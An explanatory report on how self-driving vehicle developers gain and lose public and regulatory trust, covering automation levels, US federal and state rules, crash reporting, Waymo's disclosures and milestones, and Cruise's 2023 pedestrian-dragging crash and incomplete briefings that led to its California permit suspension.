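# How developers of self-driving vehicles build and lose public and regulatory trust

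## Who has to trust a driverless vehicle, and with what

A driverless vehicle is a car, truck or shuttle that a computer drives with no person at the wheel. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the leading US operator of driverless taxis, or robotaxis. Aurora hauls freight in driverless trucks. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran robotaxis in San Francisco until it lost its permit in 2023. Tesla sells software that drives while the customer supervises, and has started its own taxi service.

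Developers of self-driving vehicles ask other people to accept a risk that those people cannot measure. Neither a passenger nor a cyclist in the next lane can inspect the software, and even the officials who license the vehicles work largely from documents that the companies write. Acceptance therefore depends a good deal on what a company tells people and on whether they have reason to believe it.

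### Driver assistance and automated driving

Engineers sort driving automation into numbered levels, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, defines in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). A Level 1 feature helps with either steering or speed. A Level 2 system handles both at once, but the human "must remain fully and continuously engaged in the driving task". At Level 3 the car does all the driving in some conditions, and the human must take over when the system signals. At Level 4 nobody in the car needs to be ready to take over, so long as the vehicle stays within its operating domain, meaning the places, roads, speeds and weather its maker designed it for. A Level 5 system would drive anywhere.

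Level 2 products are driver-assistance systems. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 product, despite its name. Systems at Level 3 and above are automated driving systems, and robotaxis and driverless trucks are Level 4.

Driver assistance and automated driving differ in what the human has to do, not in how well the vehicle drives. A car can steer for an hour without a mistake and still be Level 2 driver assistance, because its maker relies on the driver to catch any mistake. A prototype robotaxi with a safety driver aboard counts as an automated driving system, because NHTSA classifies a prototype by what its maker intends the finished system to do. Companies choose the label themselves when they report crashes, and NHTSA has found driver assistance reported as automated driving and vice versa.

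Legal responsibility also depends on whether a person or the system is driving. With driver assistance, the person in the driver's seat is responsible for the driving. In Texas, when an automated driving system is engaged, the law treats the system as the vehicle's operator, and the citation goes to the owner or the company that holds the state's authorization, according to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025). Since July 1, 2026, California police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

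This also explains how companies sell the two products. The owner of a car with driver assistance is its backup and can take over on any road the software handles badly. A driverless vehicle needs somebody else to keep it inside its operating domain, advise it in uncertain situations (remote assistance), fetch it when it stops across a junction and talk to the fire crew it is blocking. California's rules require a company to answer first responders within 30 seconds and to direct its vehicles out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's order. A company with depots and a control room can do all this, but a private owner mostly cannot. The obstacle is more practical than legal, at least in Texas, where an individual who owns an automated vehicle for personal use needs no state authorization.

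### Who can say no

Carmakers in the United States certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal official approves a new car before it goes on sale. NHTSA acts afterwards, by investigating defects and overseeing recalls. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) reports that the Department of Transportation kept this arrangement in its September 2026 national strategy, which also leaves licensing, registration and traffic law to the states.

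The existing standards cover things like brakes, lamps and mirrors, but they also leave a gap for automated driving because none of them tests whether the software drives well. An entry in the federal rulemaking agenda, which the Office of Management and Budget publishes, acknowledges that no uniform way exists to assess the safety of these systems, and gives October 2026 as the date for a first request for comments on one. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, wants objective tests of driving behaviour in force before the current presidential term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Until then, the agency will normally wait for problems to appear before acting, as happened with Waymo's 2026 recall of thousands of cars after some had driven through construction zones at speed.

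A company needs federal permission in advance only if its vehicle does not meet a federal standard, typically because it has no pedals or other human controls. The company must then apply for an exemption. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes the procedure. NHTSA publishes the application, takes public comments, and must find both that the exemption serves the public interest and that it meets one of four statutory grounds, for instance that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. Since June 2025 the agency has also been able to attach operating terms that it can widen or change as the system develops. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, received the first exemption of its kind, for commercial deployment, on July 30, 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026). A robotaxi that keeps its steering wheel and pedals and meets the other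 standards needs no exemption, so vehicles with unconventional designs get the most federal scrutiny in advance.

States fill part of the gap in very different ways. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (the California DMV) grants permits in stages. Under rules it adopted in April 2026, a company tests first with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to deploy commercially (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Each testing phase requires at least 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. The company must also supply a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

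The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires an applicant for a Level 4 permit to submit its test mileage, its federal crash reports from the past year, and records of braking events and of vehicles that became stuck. The applicant must also certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside the operating domain it has named. Officials may bring in outside experts to review the safety case. Once a fleet is running, the department can limit its size, location, speed or weather conditions without withdrawing the permit.

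Texas requires far less. Since May 28, 2026, a company has needed an authorization to carry people or goods without a human driver. According to the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the company must acknowledge in writing that its vehicles can obey traffic law, can bring themselves to a safe state if the system fails, comply with federal law, and carry a recording device and insurance. It must also certify that it has given the state police a plan for emergency crews. The authorization has no fee or expiry date. The department must approve any complete application, so an authorization is not evidence that any official trusts the company.

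Withdrawing one on safety grounds is slow. The department can act only where a vehicle's operation has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury, and it must first give the company notice and time to fix the problem. But it can suspend a company immediately for failing to update its paperwork.

Riders and other road users have less formal power. Riders can decline to book, but pedestrians can only complain, sue or press politicians to act. In Texas, anyone can now look up whether a company holds an authorization and file a safety complaint, according to the Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026).

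### What companies must report after a crash

NHTSA acts after crashes happen, so it needs to learn about them. Before 2021, it learned of crashes involving automation haphazardly, from the press, the police or companies that chose to report them. Its Standing General Order now requires named manufacturers and operators, but not individual owners or drivers, to file federal crash reports.

The current version took effect on June 16, 2025. A company must report a crash within five days if its system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before impact and someone was killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was struck, or an airbag deployed. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if any vehicle needed towing. Less serious crashes of automated vehicles go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the vehicle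 hit something or crashed alone. Driver-assistance systems have no monthly report, so a car using one can hit a wall and be towed away without any federal report if no airbag deploys and nobody goes to hospital. Raw crash counts for the two kinds of system are therefore not comparable.

Counts from before and after June 2025 are also not comparable. The earlier version of the reporting order covered every crash of an automated vehicle, as well as driver-assistance crashes in which a vehicle was towed, and gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes. In its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, NHTSA defends the longer deadline by saying that its own follow-up often began several days later anyway, and that companies usually phone about serious crashes voluntarily.

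Each report includes the vehicle's identity, whether the system was engaged, the worst injury alleged, what the vehicle was doing before impact, and a written narrative. NHTSA makes most of this public. Companies may claim confidentiality only for the software version, whether the vehicle was inside its operating domain, and the narrative. An outsider would most want these three items when judging whether the software was at fault, and Tesla has withheld its narratives. A company that reports late or untruthfully can be fined $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

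The federal crash reports do not include miles driven, so they cannot show which company is safer. A company with forty crashes may be safer than one with four if it drove a hundred times as far.

### Competence, integrity and calibration

Researchers on automated vehicles mostly define trust as a willingness to rely on something when the outcome is uncertain and one could get hurt. It includes at least competence trust, the belief that a company or machine can do the job, and integrity trust, the belief that the company is honest and has the public's interests at heart. A passenger may be sure that the car brakes in time but doubt that its maker would admit it if it hadn't. Experimenters have tested messages aimed at each kind of trust. A regulator reading a crash report relies heavily on the company's integrity, since the company wrote the report.

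Trust in a vehicle's software should match what the software can do, which is called calibrated trust. A driver whose Level 2 car has managed the same commute for three months may come to trust it too much because of its good record on easy roads, and be answering messages at the wheel when she reaches a lane closure the software cannot handle. An exhausted man leaving a party trusts too little if he refuses a robotaxi with a better crash record than ordinary drivers on those streets and drives himself home. Nobody counts the harm in his case as a failure of trust, though it may be just as real.

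Willingness to use a vehicle is also a poor stand-in for trust. *From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance* (Pan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey in which 202 people saw eight examples of driving styles, cabin designs and screen designs. The more clearly the examples seemed to fit their intended style, the more people intended to use such a vehicle, but they did not trust it more. The survey was small, found only associations, and measured intention rather than actual riding, but it is a reason to be careful about treating ridership figures as evidence that the public trusts a company.

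### When an announcement carries information

Every company developing self-driving vehicles says it takes safety seriously. Outsiders learn nothing from this, because a careless company would say it too. A claim is evidence of a good system only to the extent that companies with good systems are more likely to make it than companies with bad ones. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a system is ready. If nine in ten ready companies would announce a launch, and nine in ten unready ones would too, an announcement leaves the odds even. If only one in ten unready companies would, an announcement raises the odds to nine to one.

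Penalties for false claims and checks by outsiders can each deter a company from saying its vehicles are ready when they are not. A company that bluffs gains some amount G if it is believed and loses L if it is found out, which happens with probability p. Bluffing is worthwhile when G is greater than p × L. Fines, lawsuits and lost permits raise L, and outside checks raise p, but raising one does little if the other is close to zero. Penalties deter only deliberate lies, so outside checks are also needed to catch executives who sincerely overrate their own system.

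A milestone such as a first trip with nobody in the driver's seat is credible partly because a company that removes the driver too early risks being blamed for a crash. Bystanders can see the empty seat, but not how many times the company rehearsed the route, whether it picked a quiet hour, how much remote assistance the vehicle received, or how many earlier attempts went badly. One successful trip is also very weak evidence about the rate of rare crashes. When a milestone involves a regulator, its value as evidence depends on what that regulator requires. A California deployment permit means that officials have received test data and a safety case, while a Texas authorization means that a form was complete.

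An admission of weakness looks more credible because it can lose the company customers and give critics something to quote, but the company chooses which weakness to admit. It may pick one that is trivial, already fixed, or shared by all its rivals. Some admissions are legally required, like naming the operating domain in a California application, and show only that the company obeyed the rule. Others benefit the company. "The driver must supervise at all times" truthfully states a limit, but it also leaves the driver responsible when something goes wrong. The useful check is whether the company acts on the admission, for example by keeping its cars off the roads it says they cannot handle.

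Published data should be the easiest evidence to check, but a crash rate requires counts of both crashes and miles, and federal rules make only crash reporting compulsory. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, could calculate crash rates for Waymo because Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its driverless mileage. The researchers excluded about a quarter of the reported crashes because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or were not really crashes.

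Inventing crash counts is risky because they must agree with federal reports that carry penalties. Selecting favorable data is easier. A company can define a crash narrowly, start counting after a bad month, compare its record on mostly easy streets with that of human drivers on harder ones, or redact the crash narratives a reader would need to dispute blame. It can also publish nothing. If a rival does publish, that choice is mildly informative, but the reason could be a poor record or just a cautious legal department.

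## Google and Waymo, 2009 to 2020: public milestones and admitted limits

Google began testing self-driving cars on public roads in 2009, and in the early years it mainly told the public how many miles they had driven. The total was about 700,000 miles in August 2014 and 3.5 million in October 2017, by which time the project had become a separate company, Waymo.

Google said much less about crashes. In September 2014, California began requiring companies testing there to report crashes. The following May, the Associated Press went through the state's records, and about a dozen minor crashes came to light (Levin, 2015). Consumer Watchdog, a Californian advocacy group, had been asking Google for details for some time. At the annual shareholder meeting in June, co-founder Sergey Brin defended the company's silence as a way to protect the identities of the people involved. By then Google had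 promised to publish regular reports, and the first appeared that week, ending what Fortune (2015) called "years of silence".

### The monthly reports

That first report from Google (2015) described 12 crashes one by one. In eight of them, another vehicle hit the Google car from behind. The software was driving in six of the 12, a person was driving in five, and in the other the safety driver took over just before impact. Google wrote, "Not once was the self-driving car the cause of the accident." The descriptions support this, since the only crash a Google employee caused happened while he was driving the car himself on an errand.

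But legal fault is a narrow test, because a car that stops when the driver behind expects it to go can be rear-ended repeatedly for years without being to blame. Residents of the Phoenix suburbs later complained that Waymo's vans stopped too often and made other drivers more likely to hit them.

On February 14, 2016, a Google car moving at less than 2 mph pulled into the side of a bus travelling at 15 mph. *Google self-driving car strikes bus on California street* (Pritchard, 2016) reported that it was apparently the first crash one of the company's cars had caused. Google said "we clearly bear some responsibility" and that its test driver had also expected the bus to let the car in, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Is Google at fault for its self-driving car crash?* Google could not have kept the crash quiet, because the California DMV posts crash reports, but it also discussed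 the crash voluntarily. A month later, project director Chris Urmson showed pictures of it at the South by Southwest festival in Austin, explained that the car had wrongly guessed what the bus would do, and told the audience to expect worse days.

The monthly reports stopped after November 2016. Business Insider's *Google's newly spun-out self driving car company no longer publishes monthly accident* (2017) found that Waymo had reposted the old ones as blog entries with the crashes removed. The August 2016 entry kept that month's 126,000 autonomous miles but left out its five collisions. Waymo replied that its crash reports were on the California DMV's website. The information was still public, at least for California, but readers now had to know to look there.

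### What the miles could prove

Reporters and event organizers turned the mileage into a claim about experience. Korosec's (2016) headline was *Google's Self-Driving Cars Have More Driving Experience Than Any Human*, and SXSW's page for Urmson's talk equated 1.3 million miles with 90 years of human driving, or about 14,400 miles a year. At that rate, 90 ordinary motorists together drive 1.3 million miles every year, and hardly anyone would take a year without a death among them as proof that they drive well.

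Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research organization, worked out in 2016 how many miles would count as proof. Their report, *Driving to Safety*, starts from the US rate for human drivers in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Call the rate per mile F. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers has a chance of (1 − F)ⁿ of covering n miles without a death. To be 95% confident that a fleet with a clean record is no worse than human drivers, n has to be large enough to push that chance down to 5%:

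n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F = 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Google's self-driving cars had driven 1.3 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to cause about 0.014 deaths over that distance, so the absence of deaths was weak evidence that the software was safe. Even a fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers would have had about an 87% chance of driving that far without a death. At Waymo's 3.5 million miles, the chance would still have been about two in three.

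Because n is roughly 3 divided by the rate, commoner events need far fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock give these figures:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles with no such event, to show the fleet is no worse | Miles to show a fleet is 20% better, allowing for some events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
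| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The third column applies only to a fleet with no such events, and Google's cars had already been in 11 crashes, two of them with injuries. The last column is more realistic, and its distances shrink quickly if a fleet is much better than human drivers. Paddock told reporters that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety (Fortune, 2016). That is plainly right for deaths but too strong for crashes, because human drivers would have about 19 reported crashes over that distance and a fleet with only a handful would stand out.

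Bishop (2016), a safety engineer, proposed on a professional mailing list that crashes were a better measure than deaths. He reasoned that driverless cars will still have seat belts and airbags, so fewer crashes should mean fewer deaths. This holds if automated vehicles crash in the same ways people do. A system that avoided nearly all parking-lot scrapes but occasionally failed to detect a pedestrian while driving at 45 mph would have a low crash rate and a high death rate, and only a great many miles of driving would reveal the high death rate.

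Google's mileage was weaker evidence than the arithmetic allows for two other reasons. The human benchmark covers all roads and vehicles, including motorcycles, while Google's cars drove mostly on suburban streets in California. Google also kept changing the software, so the early miles were driven by a system no longer in use. No company relies on road miles alone, however. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 exchange among safety engineers, a researcher who had reworked the RAND problem with colleagues noted that developers already have some confidence when they begin road driving, because of the precautions they took in design. But the researcher concluded that how much anyone can learn from safe driving depends heavily on how much confidence they had at the start.

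### Counting takeovers

California also required each company testing there to report every year how often a human took over from the software, which the state calls a "disengagement". A takeover counts if the software detects a failure in itself, or if safe operation requires the test driver to take control. Google first reported 341 takeovers in 424,331 miles over 14 months. Waymo (2016) reported 124 in 635,868 miles for the following year, so the rate fell from 0.80 to 0.20 per thousand miles.

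People used the counts to rank companies. Urmson told the Washington Post that the first set was "a pretty good sign of progress", while outside experts advised some skepticism, according to *Google Reports Some Close Calls in Tests of Self-Driving Cars* (2016). When the second set came out, Fortune (2017) and Consumer Watchdog, a critic of the company, both put Waymo in the lead.

Waymo's own breakdown shows that about 95% of the improvement in its headline takeover rate came from the software detecting a fault and handing over control less often. These takeovers fell by 89%, from 0.64 to 0.07 per thousand miles, while those in which the test driver judged it unsafe to go on fell only from 0.16 to 0.13. The larger drop could reflect sturdier hardware or fewer false alarms, but Waymo set the alarm thresholds itself, and the count does not show whether the car improved or the alarm became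 less sensitive.

The disengagement count has other defects, which apply to every company. Waymo's cars switched out of autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, and Waymo decided which of these were relevant to safety, partly by replaying them in a simulator. Nearly all its California miles were in and around suburban Mountain View, so a company with better software could easily have had a worse count in central San Francisco. A company that wanted a low count could also press its test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which is dangerous. Waymo rightly told the state that its objective in testing was "not to minimize disengagements".

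Fortune (2016) reported that test drivers took over for safety reasons 69 times in Google's first reporting period, and that in Google's simulations 13 of those cases would have ended with the car hitting something. The software would have been at fault in 10 of the 13, including two involving traffic cones. That is about one simulated contact per 33,000 miles. The simulated contacts are a more useful measure than the total of 341 disengagements, but nobody outside the company could check the simulator.

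### From Austin to Phoenix

On October 20, 2015, Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through Austin, Texas in a Google prototype with no steering wheel or pedals and a top speed of 25 mph. Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016), by the engineer who had invited Mahan, describes a trip through ordinary traffic without a police escort, including four-way stops, a school bus, a pedestrian with a stroller and left turns across oncoming cars. NOLN's *Google's Historic Journey in Austin* reports that Nathaniel Fairfield, an engineer on the project, rode with Mahan for the first half and then got out.

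The ride tested Google's confidence in the car. The company had scrutinized the car's performance for six months beforehand, Fairfield explained in NZ Herald's *Google says it has driven more than 2 million miles*, and a crash with a blind man alone in the car would have been disastrous for the project. Waymo has since described the setting as "the busy streets of Austin" in a 2020 post and as residential streets in a 2023 post. It was a single low-speed trip, and the fleet drove its next million miles with test drivers aboard.

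No official had to assess the car beforehand either. At the time, California required a trained driver behind the wheel, while Austin had no rules on testing. Waymo was free to choose whether and when to tell the public about the ride, and it announced it nearly 14 months later, in December 2016, on the day it launched as a company. If the car had stopped halfway and waited for rescue, probably nobody outside the project would have known.

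The third milestone was a safety report, *On the Road to Fully Self-Driving*, which Waymo published in October 2017. It followed the 12 safety topics that the US Department of Transportation had encouraged developers to address. The report describes backup steering, braking and computing, a 91-acre mock town where staff jumped out of canvas bags in front of the cars, and a simulator that ran up to eight million miles a day. It also describes the conditions the cars were designed to drive in, including weather no worse than light to moderate rain, and states that the software will not plan a route outside the mapped area.

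Waymo's safety report gives no crash rate, takeover rate or threshold a car had to meet before Waymo removed the human driver. Readers could learn how Waymo approached safety, but had to take the results on trust. Waymo also wrote that "open communication about safety" was at the core of its culture, less than a year after it had removed the crash descriptions from its website.

The report did disclose a problem with Google's earlier work. In 2012 the company tested a system that drove itself on the freeway but needed a person ready to take over (Level 3). The company's own testers trusted it too much and stopped watching the road closely enough to take control safely. Waymo gave this as part of its reason for removing the human driver altogether, so the admission also supported its strategy.

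On October 8, 2020, Waymo opened rider-only service to the public in a 50-square-mile area of the Phoenix suburbs. According to Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020), it had run a paid service there since late 2018 with a safety driver in every car, and had given driverless rides to a few hundred customers from the summer of 2019. Those customers had signed agreements not to discuss their experiences publicly. Only 5 to 10% of Waymo's rides in 2020 were driverless before the opening. After it, an ordinary customer could for the first time film a bad trip and post it. The public service is the best evidence of the four milestones because Waymo had to perform every day in front of people it had not selected.

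Three weeks later Waymo published crash figures for Phoenix. Since the start of 2019 its cars had been in 18 minor incidents, or one about every 339,000 miles, and safety drivers had prevented 29 more, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Issues Self-Driving Car Incident Score Card for Phoenix Area* (2020). The prevented incidents also matter for a service without drivers, which would have no one in the car to prevent them. Including them gives 47 incidents in about 6.1 million miles, or one every 130,000. Silicon UK's *Waymo Publishes Safety Data On Self-Driving Cars* called this the first such disclosure. It was the first under the Waymo name, but the 2015 and 2016 reports came earlier.

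Waymo was generous to publish the prevented incidents, as no rule required it. But the figures came mostly from cars with a person ready to intervene. By Waymo's later count, its cars drove about 74,000 miles in Phoenix in 2020 with nobody at the wheel. Human drivers have a reported crash about every 526,000 miles, so that distance was too short to show much about the driverless service. Waymo's much larger mileage since then provides more evidence.

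### Snow, rain and dates

Urmson volunteered a list of the cars' limits in MIT Technology Review's *Hidden Obstacles for Google's Self-Driving Cars* (2014). The cars had never driven in snow, and heavy rain was too dangerous to test in. They could not detect potholes, tell a rock from crumpled paper or notice a police officer waving at them from the roadside. They also needed a detailed map of the whole route in advance, and Google had mapped only a few thousand miles of US roads.

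At the South by Southwest festival in 2016, Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, said snow was a problem because the car finds its position by comparing what it senses with a map, and snow covers the landmarks. He expected the technology to come first to places with good weather and easy roads. He said newspapers predicted it would take "maybe three years, maybe it's thirty years", and that both were true, depending on the place.

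John Krafcik, Waymo's chief executive, was more pessimistic in November 2018, weeks before the company started charging for rides. In Bloomberg News' *Self-driving cars won't be the norm for decades* (2018), he called the technology "really, really hard" and did not expect it ever to work in all weather. By the next summer, however, Waymo (2019) presented fog, dust, snow and heavy rain mainly as problems for human eyesight that its sensors might overcome, though it acknowledged that neither people nor machines should drive in some conditions.

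The company acted on these admissions. Waymo's *Sensing in the rain* (2016) said that the cars pulled over and waited during storms, and the company opened its first public service in the desert.

Google was less reliable about dates. Urmson told MIT Technology Review that he wanted the cars ready before his 11-year-old son turned 16, which meant about 2019. In 2019 Waymo was carrying a few hundred people without a driver, in Arizona, under non-disclosure agreements. Google also announced in May 2014 that none of its future cars would have a steering wheel. By 2017 the fleet consisted of Chrysler minivans, which still had steering wheels in 2020, with a label asking riders to keep their hands off. The paid service opened on time in 2018 but kept its safety drivers for almost two more years.

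Urmson's 2016 forecast of "three years" was nearly right for a few people. In 2019, when he was at Aurora, he predicted that self-driving cars would be everywhere in 30 to 50 years, according to Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?* His targets were less firm than the dated forecasts that Elon Musk has repeatedly missed at Tesla, and Urmson called his a "personal deadline". Still, Google and Waymo were better at identifying the difficulties than at estimating how long it would take to solve them.

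### How reporters and officials responded

Google's first admissions drew bad headlines. Within days of Urmson's 2014 list of the cars' limits, Business Insider ran the headline *Google's Self-Driving Cars Won't Work In Heavy Rain Or On Most Roads*. Specialists were more favorable. Michael Wagner, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said it was important for Google to be open about the limits, and Steven Shladover of the University of California, Berkeley complained that the public already thought all the problems were solved.

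By 2016 press coverage had become more favorable. In *What Google's Self-Driving Car Team Learned From Hitting That Bus*, Gizmodo's reporter thought Urmson's openness had "convinced a few more people", and the headline of The Next Web's *Great Techspectations* (2016) called a 30-year wait a good thing. These were technology reporters' impressions, and neither article measured public opinion. The advocates who had pressed for the monthly reports responded to the first one by asking for more detail, according to Ratchet+Wrench (2015).

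Officials seem to have responded to things other than Google's crash reports. Austin's mayor, Steve Adler, called the city "the Kitty Hawk of driverless cars" after Waymo revealed the 2015 ride, but the city had set no conditions for it to meet. Bloom (2016) reported that federal regulators changed their reading of who counts as a driver in February 2016. That change settled a legal definition and did not alter California's separate rules. Google's monthly crash reports did not lead California to drop any of its requirements for the company.

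The end of those reports is the closest thing to a test of whether openness won Google and Waymo more freedom from regulators. If it had, Waymo should have faced some setback when it stopped publishing them. A spokeswoman for the California DMV said only that the law did not require the reports. della Cava's *Waymo blog to stop shaming humans* treated the change as good manners toward other drivers. Waymo went on to open in Arizona, where residents had been complaining about its vans. The openness did Google and Waymo no lasting harm and won them some goodwill in the press, but there is no sign in the record up to 2020 that any regulator let them do more because of it.

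## Cruise, 2023: a crash, an incomplete account and the loss of a permit

Google and Waymo gained little from regulators by being open, but Cruise's experience in 2023 suggests that giving an incomplete account can do a company serious harm. Cruise, which was about 80% owned by General Motors (GM), began offering driverless rides in San Francisco in 2021 and charging for them in June 2022. By the autumn of 2023 its cars had driven more than five million miles. On the evening of October 2, one of them ran over a pedestrian. Cruise was due to meet the California DMV the next day to discuss expanding its San Francisco fleet.

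The fullest account of what followed is a 105-page report that Cruise (2024) filed with the state. It was written by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and GM had hired. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents, but it did not interview any regulators. An appendix by the engineering firm Exponent reconstructs the crash, though Cruise redacted parts of it.

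### The crash

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, the robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were crossing Market Street side by side on a green light. A woman crossing ahead of them against the signal walked through the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, and she tumbled over its hood and roof into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. It had started to brake and steer away only a quarter of a second before the impact, and had slowed from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. The Nissan's driver fled.

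Exponent found that the software had tracked the woman and the Nissan correctly before they collided, but had not predicted that either would enter the Cruise car's lane. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, since people take roughly two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. Luu, who published detailed notes on the report, quotes a former self-driving executive who guessed that most drivers would have stopped when they saw a collision in the next lane. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, because Cruise redacted the data on the car's stopping distance.

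The robotaxi's next move, pulling over, is harder to excuse. After a collision, the software was designed to make an emergency stop or, if it rated the impact less severe, pull over out of traffic. The rating depended partly on which side of the car was hit. Just before impact, the laser sensors had a clear view only of the woman's raised leg, which stuck out toward the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop.

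The car halted for less than a tenth of a second and then started moving again to find the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map had mislabeled the lane's edge. It reached 7.7 mph and dragged the woman about 20 feet. It stopped because one rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise, it could have continued for up to 100 feet while looking for a place to stop. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

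A human driver caused the collision, but Cruise's software caused the dragging. Over the next three weeks, Cruise talked readily about the human driver's role and said very little about the dragging.

### What Cruise knew by morning

Early news reports blamed the robotaxi, partly because the fire department's statement did not mention the Nissan. Within minutes, Cruise had a 14-second video that showed the reports were wrong, and its executives spent the night trying to correct them. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, wanted to release only the four seconds in which the Nissan hit the woman. At 12:53 a.m. Cruise published a statement about the hit-and-run driver. Its staff also showed reporters a slowed-down, 21-second version of the video, which ended before the robotaxi dragged the woman.

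Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that anyone in Cruise's offices knew at that point that the car had moved again. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood along the road, but nobody told the executives what the pictures meant.

At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, told an internal chat channel with 77 members that the car had driven on for one or two car lengths. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian had been underneath, and Wood replied, "I believe so." The complete 45-second video had been ready since 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not alert anyone to it until 6:28. Staff discussed the dragging at a 6:00 crisis meeting of more than 100 people, and the senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45.

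They also discussed correcting the public statement and decided against it. One participant recalled that they thought Cruise would "lose credibility" by editing it. Well into the afternoon, Cruise's press staff were still telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact, and CNBC, ABC News and others published versions of this. The staff stopped making the claim only on October 13, when a company lawyer objected to it.

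### Five briefings in one day

Cruise briefed officials quickly and often. Wood was to play the full video in each meeting and then take questions, which several employees described as letting the video speak for itself.

| Time, October 3 | Audience | The video | Did they discuss the dragging? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 a.m. | Mayor's office | Played twice over a poor connection | No |
| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | Froze or blacked out; once, Wood paused it after the impact and never resumed | No |
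| 11:30 a.m. | California DMV and Highway Patrol | Most Cruise staff recall playing all of it, with glitches; the DMV recalls that it ended at the first stop | No |
| About 12:30 p.m. | California Public Utilities Commission, by phone | Not played; the two sides dispute whether Cruise offered it | No |
| 3:30 p.m. | City transport, police and fire officials | Played as many as six times without trouble | Yes, after officials asked |

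Cruise's staff knew that the dragging mattered. While preparing for the NHTSA meeting, deputy general counsel Alicia Fenrick called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly", and the team drafted an explanation of it. They chose to show the full video so that nobody could accuse them of "hiding the ball", but planned to give the explanation only if someone asked. Officials who had watched a frozen screen did not know to ask about it. Afterwards, the team marked the explanation "[Not discussed]" in its notes.

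The 3:30 meeting shows that officials could have learned what happened from the full video. The connection was good, and one official asked whether the car was really moving while the woman was under it. Cruise's staff confirmed that it was. Two of the four employees in that meeting were also seeing the full video for the first time, and the car's second movement startled them both.

Cruise had several chances that day to correct its earlier briefings. After the DMV meeting, Fenrick wrote to a colleague that "no regulator has really clued in" to the car's movement, according to Luu. At 12:40 p.m. engineers showed the senior leaders a chart of the movement and asked whether to ground the fleet. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it, and nobody called the regulators back.

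Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m., after the agency asked for it. Its federal crash report, filed an hour later, left out the dragging, although NHTSA requires a description of what happens after a crash as well as during it. A paralegal drafted the report, and Cruise's lawyers approved it. The paralegal said he had not known about the dragging. In an update about a week later, Cruise stated that there was nothing new. The third report, in early November, was the first to mention that the car had pulled the woman forward, which Cruise added at GM's urging.

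### The suspension

Forbes first reported the dragging on October 6, after a San Francisco politician told its reporter about it. The DMV learned of it from another government agency and asked Cruise for the complete footage on October 10. Three days later, Cruise showed the department a nine-minute video without the camera angles that showed the dragging most clearly. The officials asked for the original, and Cruise uploaded it that day.

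At a meeting on October 16, DMV and Highway Patrol officials accused Cruise of misleading them. One Highway Patrol official said they felt "punked", according to a Cruise vice president who spoke to him that evening. She told colleagues that she had smoothed things over. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to test and deploy vehicles without a driver, effective immediately.

The California DMV gave two grounds for its order. The car's behavior raised doubts about whether Cruise's driverless vehicles could respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians, and Cruise had failed on October 3 to disclose the pullover, which hindered the department's ability to judge the vehicles' safety. In its public statement, the department also accused Cruise of having "misrepresented" safety information, according to Times of San Diego. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*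 (2023) set no end date for the suspension.

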